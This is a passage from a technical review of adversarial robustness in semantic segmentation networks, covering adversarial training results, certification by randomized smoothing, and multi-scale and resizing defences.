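| 5 steps, 50 epochs, ordinary | 6 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| 5 steps, 50 epochs, robust | 6 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| 5 steps, 300 epochs, ordinary | 36 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

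A short run of adversarial training gives no protection when it starts from an ordinary classifier, but the same training from a robust classifier preserves most of the mIoU under attacks of size 4/255. With five attack steps, starting from a robust classifier gives about the same result as training for six times as many epochs from an ordinary one. It lowers mIoU on clean images by two points. By comparison, the mIoU of the three-scale DeepLab v2 fell to 15.5 at 8/255 after just ten attack steps.

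The protection is still limited. On ADE20K, which has many more classes, the equivalent network's score falls from 31.7 on clean images to 17.2 at 4/255 and 4.9 at 8/255.

Robustness also depends on the mix of clean and perturbed training images. When Halmosi and colleagues attacked networks trained on half clean and half perturbed images, the performance of every one fell to nearly zero. The networks they themselves trained only on perturbed images kept some robustness but lost much of their clean performance. On Cityscapes, a PSPNet trained only on SegPGD images had a clean mIoU of 31.2, compared with 66.3 after ordinary training, and kept 20.3 under attack. Croce and colleagues also trained only on perturbed images, but their networks lost little clean performance on Pascal VOC.

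*SemSegBench & DetecBench* concluded in 2025 that adversarial training can help but still leaves a large gap in reliability. In 2026, Matyasko and colleagues still used Croce and colleagues' networks as their robust examples on Pascal VOC and ADE20K.

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training with an attack that starts on correctly labelled pixels of low confidence and then spreads to more confident ones. The best DeepLabv3 trained this way has an mIoU of 71.49 on clean images from Pascal VOC, 39.88 after ten steps of PGD and 26.59 after 20. The 13-point fall between ten and 20 steps suggests that a longer attack would do more damage. The training also combines clean and perturbed images, as it did for the networks that Halmosi and colleagues broke. The scores are higher than those of competing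 training methods in the same tests, but they do not establish how robust the network is.

### Certified segmentation

A network that scores well after adversarial training could still fail against a better attack. Certification guarantees robustness to every perturbation up to a certain size. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists randomised smoothing as one of the two main approaches to certification.

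*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes how Fischer and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing to segmentation in 2021. Their system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, segments each copy and finds the most frequent class at each pixel. It assigns that class to the pixel if the class's probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$ of at least 0.5, and otherwise abstains.

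For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, *Position* (2025) gives the general formula for the certified radius:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the top class, $p_B$ is an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the top class has a probability of at least $\tau$, the runner-up has at most $1-\tau$, and the formula reduces to

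$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) explains that using the same threshold at every pixel allows a guarantee for the whole image. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below $r$ can then change the label of any certified pixel. The guarantee applies to the smoothed system, not to the original network run once. It does not cover pixels where the system abstains, and a certified label can still be wrong.

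The guarantee covers perturbations only up to a Euclidean length that is small compared with the usual perturbation budget. With $\sigma = 0.25$ on a range of 0 to 1 and $\tau = 0.75$, the radius is about 0.17. An attacker who changes all 750,000 values of a 500 by 500 pixel image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 27. The certificate covers a change of 43/255 to a single value, but only about 0.05/255 per value if the attacker changes every value equally. Certified scores and scores under a budget of 8/255 therefore measure different things, and *Position* argues that certification does not yet make a model secure.

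The system also has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of noisy copies. With 250,000 pixels, even a 0.1% chance of error per pixel could produce 250 false certificates. A stricter test avoids this but requires more passes through the network or more abstentions.

Randomised smoothing works with any network, including one that resizes its input and fuses several scales. Fusion could increase the number of certified pixels if it makes the labels more stable under noise, but the certificate would come from the smoothing.

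### Adding scales to an adversarially trained network

None of these evaluations tests whether multi-scale inference makes an adversarially trained segmentation network more robust. Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined several resolutions with some adversarial training in image classifiers, but they tested them with an attack that later proved too weak.

Rescaling might help an adversarially trained network, because an attacker who has to fool several scales must share one perturbation budget among them, and fooling such a network takes more of that budget. The UPerNet above has an mIoU of 34.6 at a budget of 8/255 but 64.9 at 4/255. If attacking three scales weakened the perturbation as much as a substantial cut in the budget, the gain could be large.

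On the other hand, adversarial training may make the scales easier to attack together. Jiang and Chen found that perturbations made on an adversarially trained classifier transferred to other classifiers much better than those made on an ordinary one. If the same applies between scales, attacking all of them at once would be nearly as effective as attacking one. A network adversarially trained at only one size might also be less robust at the others, so adding those sizes could weaken it.

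A useful experiment would run the same adversarially trained network at one scale and at three, and attack both versions until their scores stop falling. It should also compare the three-scale version with a larger single-scale network, because three scales take about 1.8 times the computation of one. In tests by Croce and colleagues, a larger backbone raised mIoU at 8/255 from 34.6 to 36.4.

### Attackers who do not expect resizing

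Resizing can still stop a perturbation computed for a fixed image size, as halving the image did for DeepLab v2. But halving also makes that network less accurate on clean images. A smaller size change reduces accuracy less but also protects less, especially against one-step attacks.

Perturbations made with dynamic scaling work at many sizes, so an attacker can defeat a rescaling defence without knowing about it. Resizing takes little computation and is therefore most useful as an extra layer against ready-made perturbations, added to a network that resists attacks without it.

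The choice of resizing method has a more lasting benefit against image-scaling attacks, since area scaling works even when the attacker knows about it.
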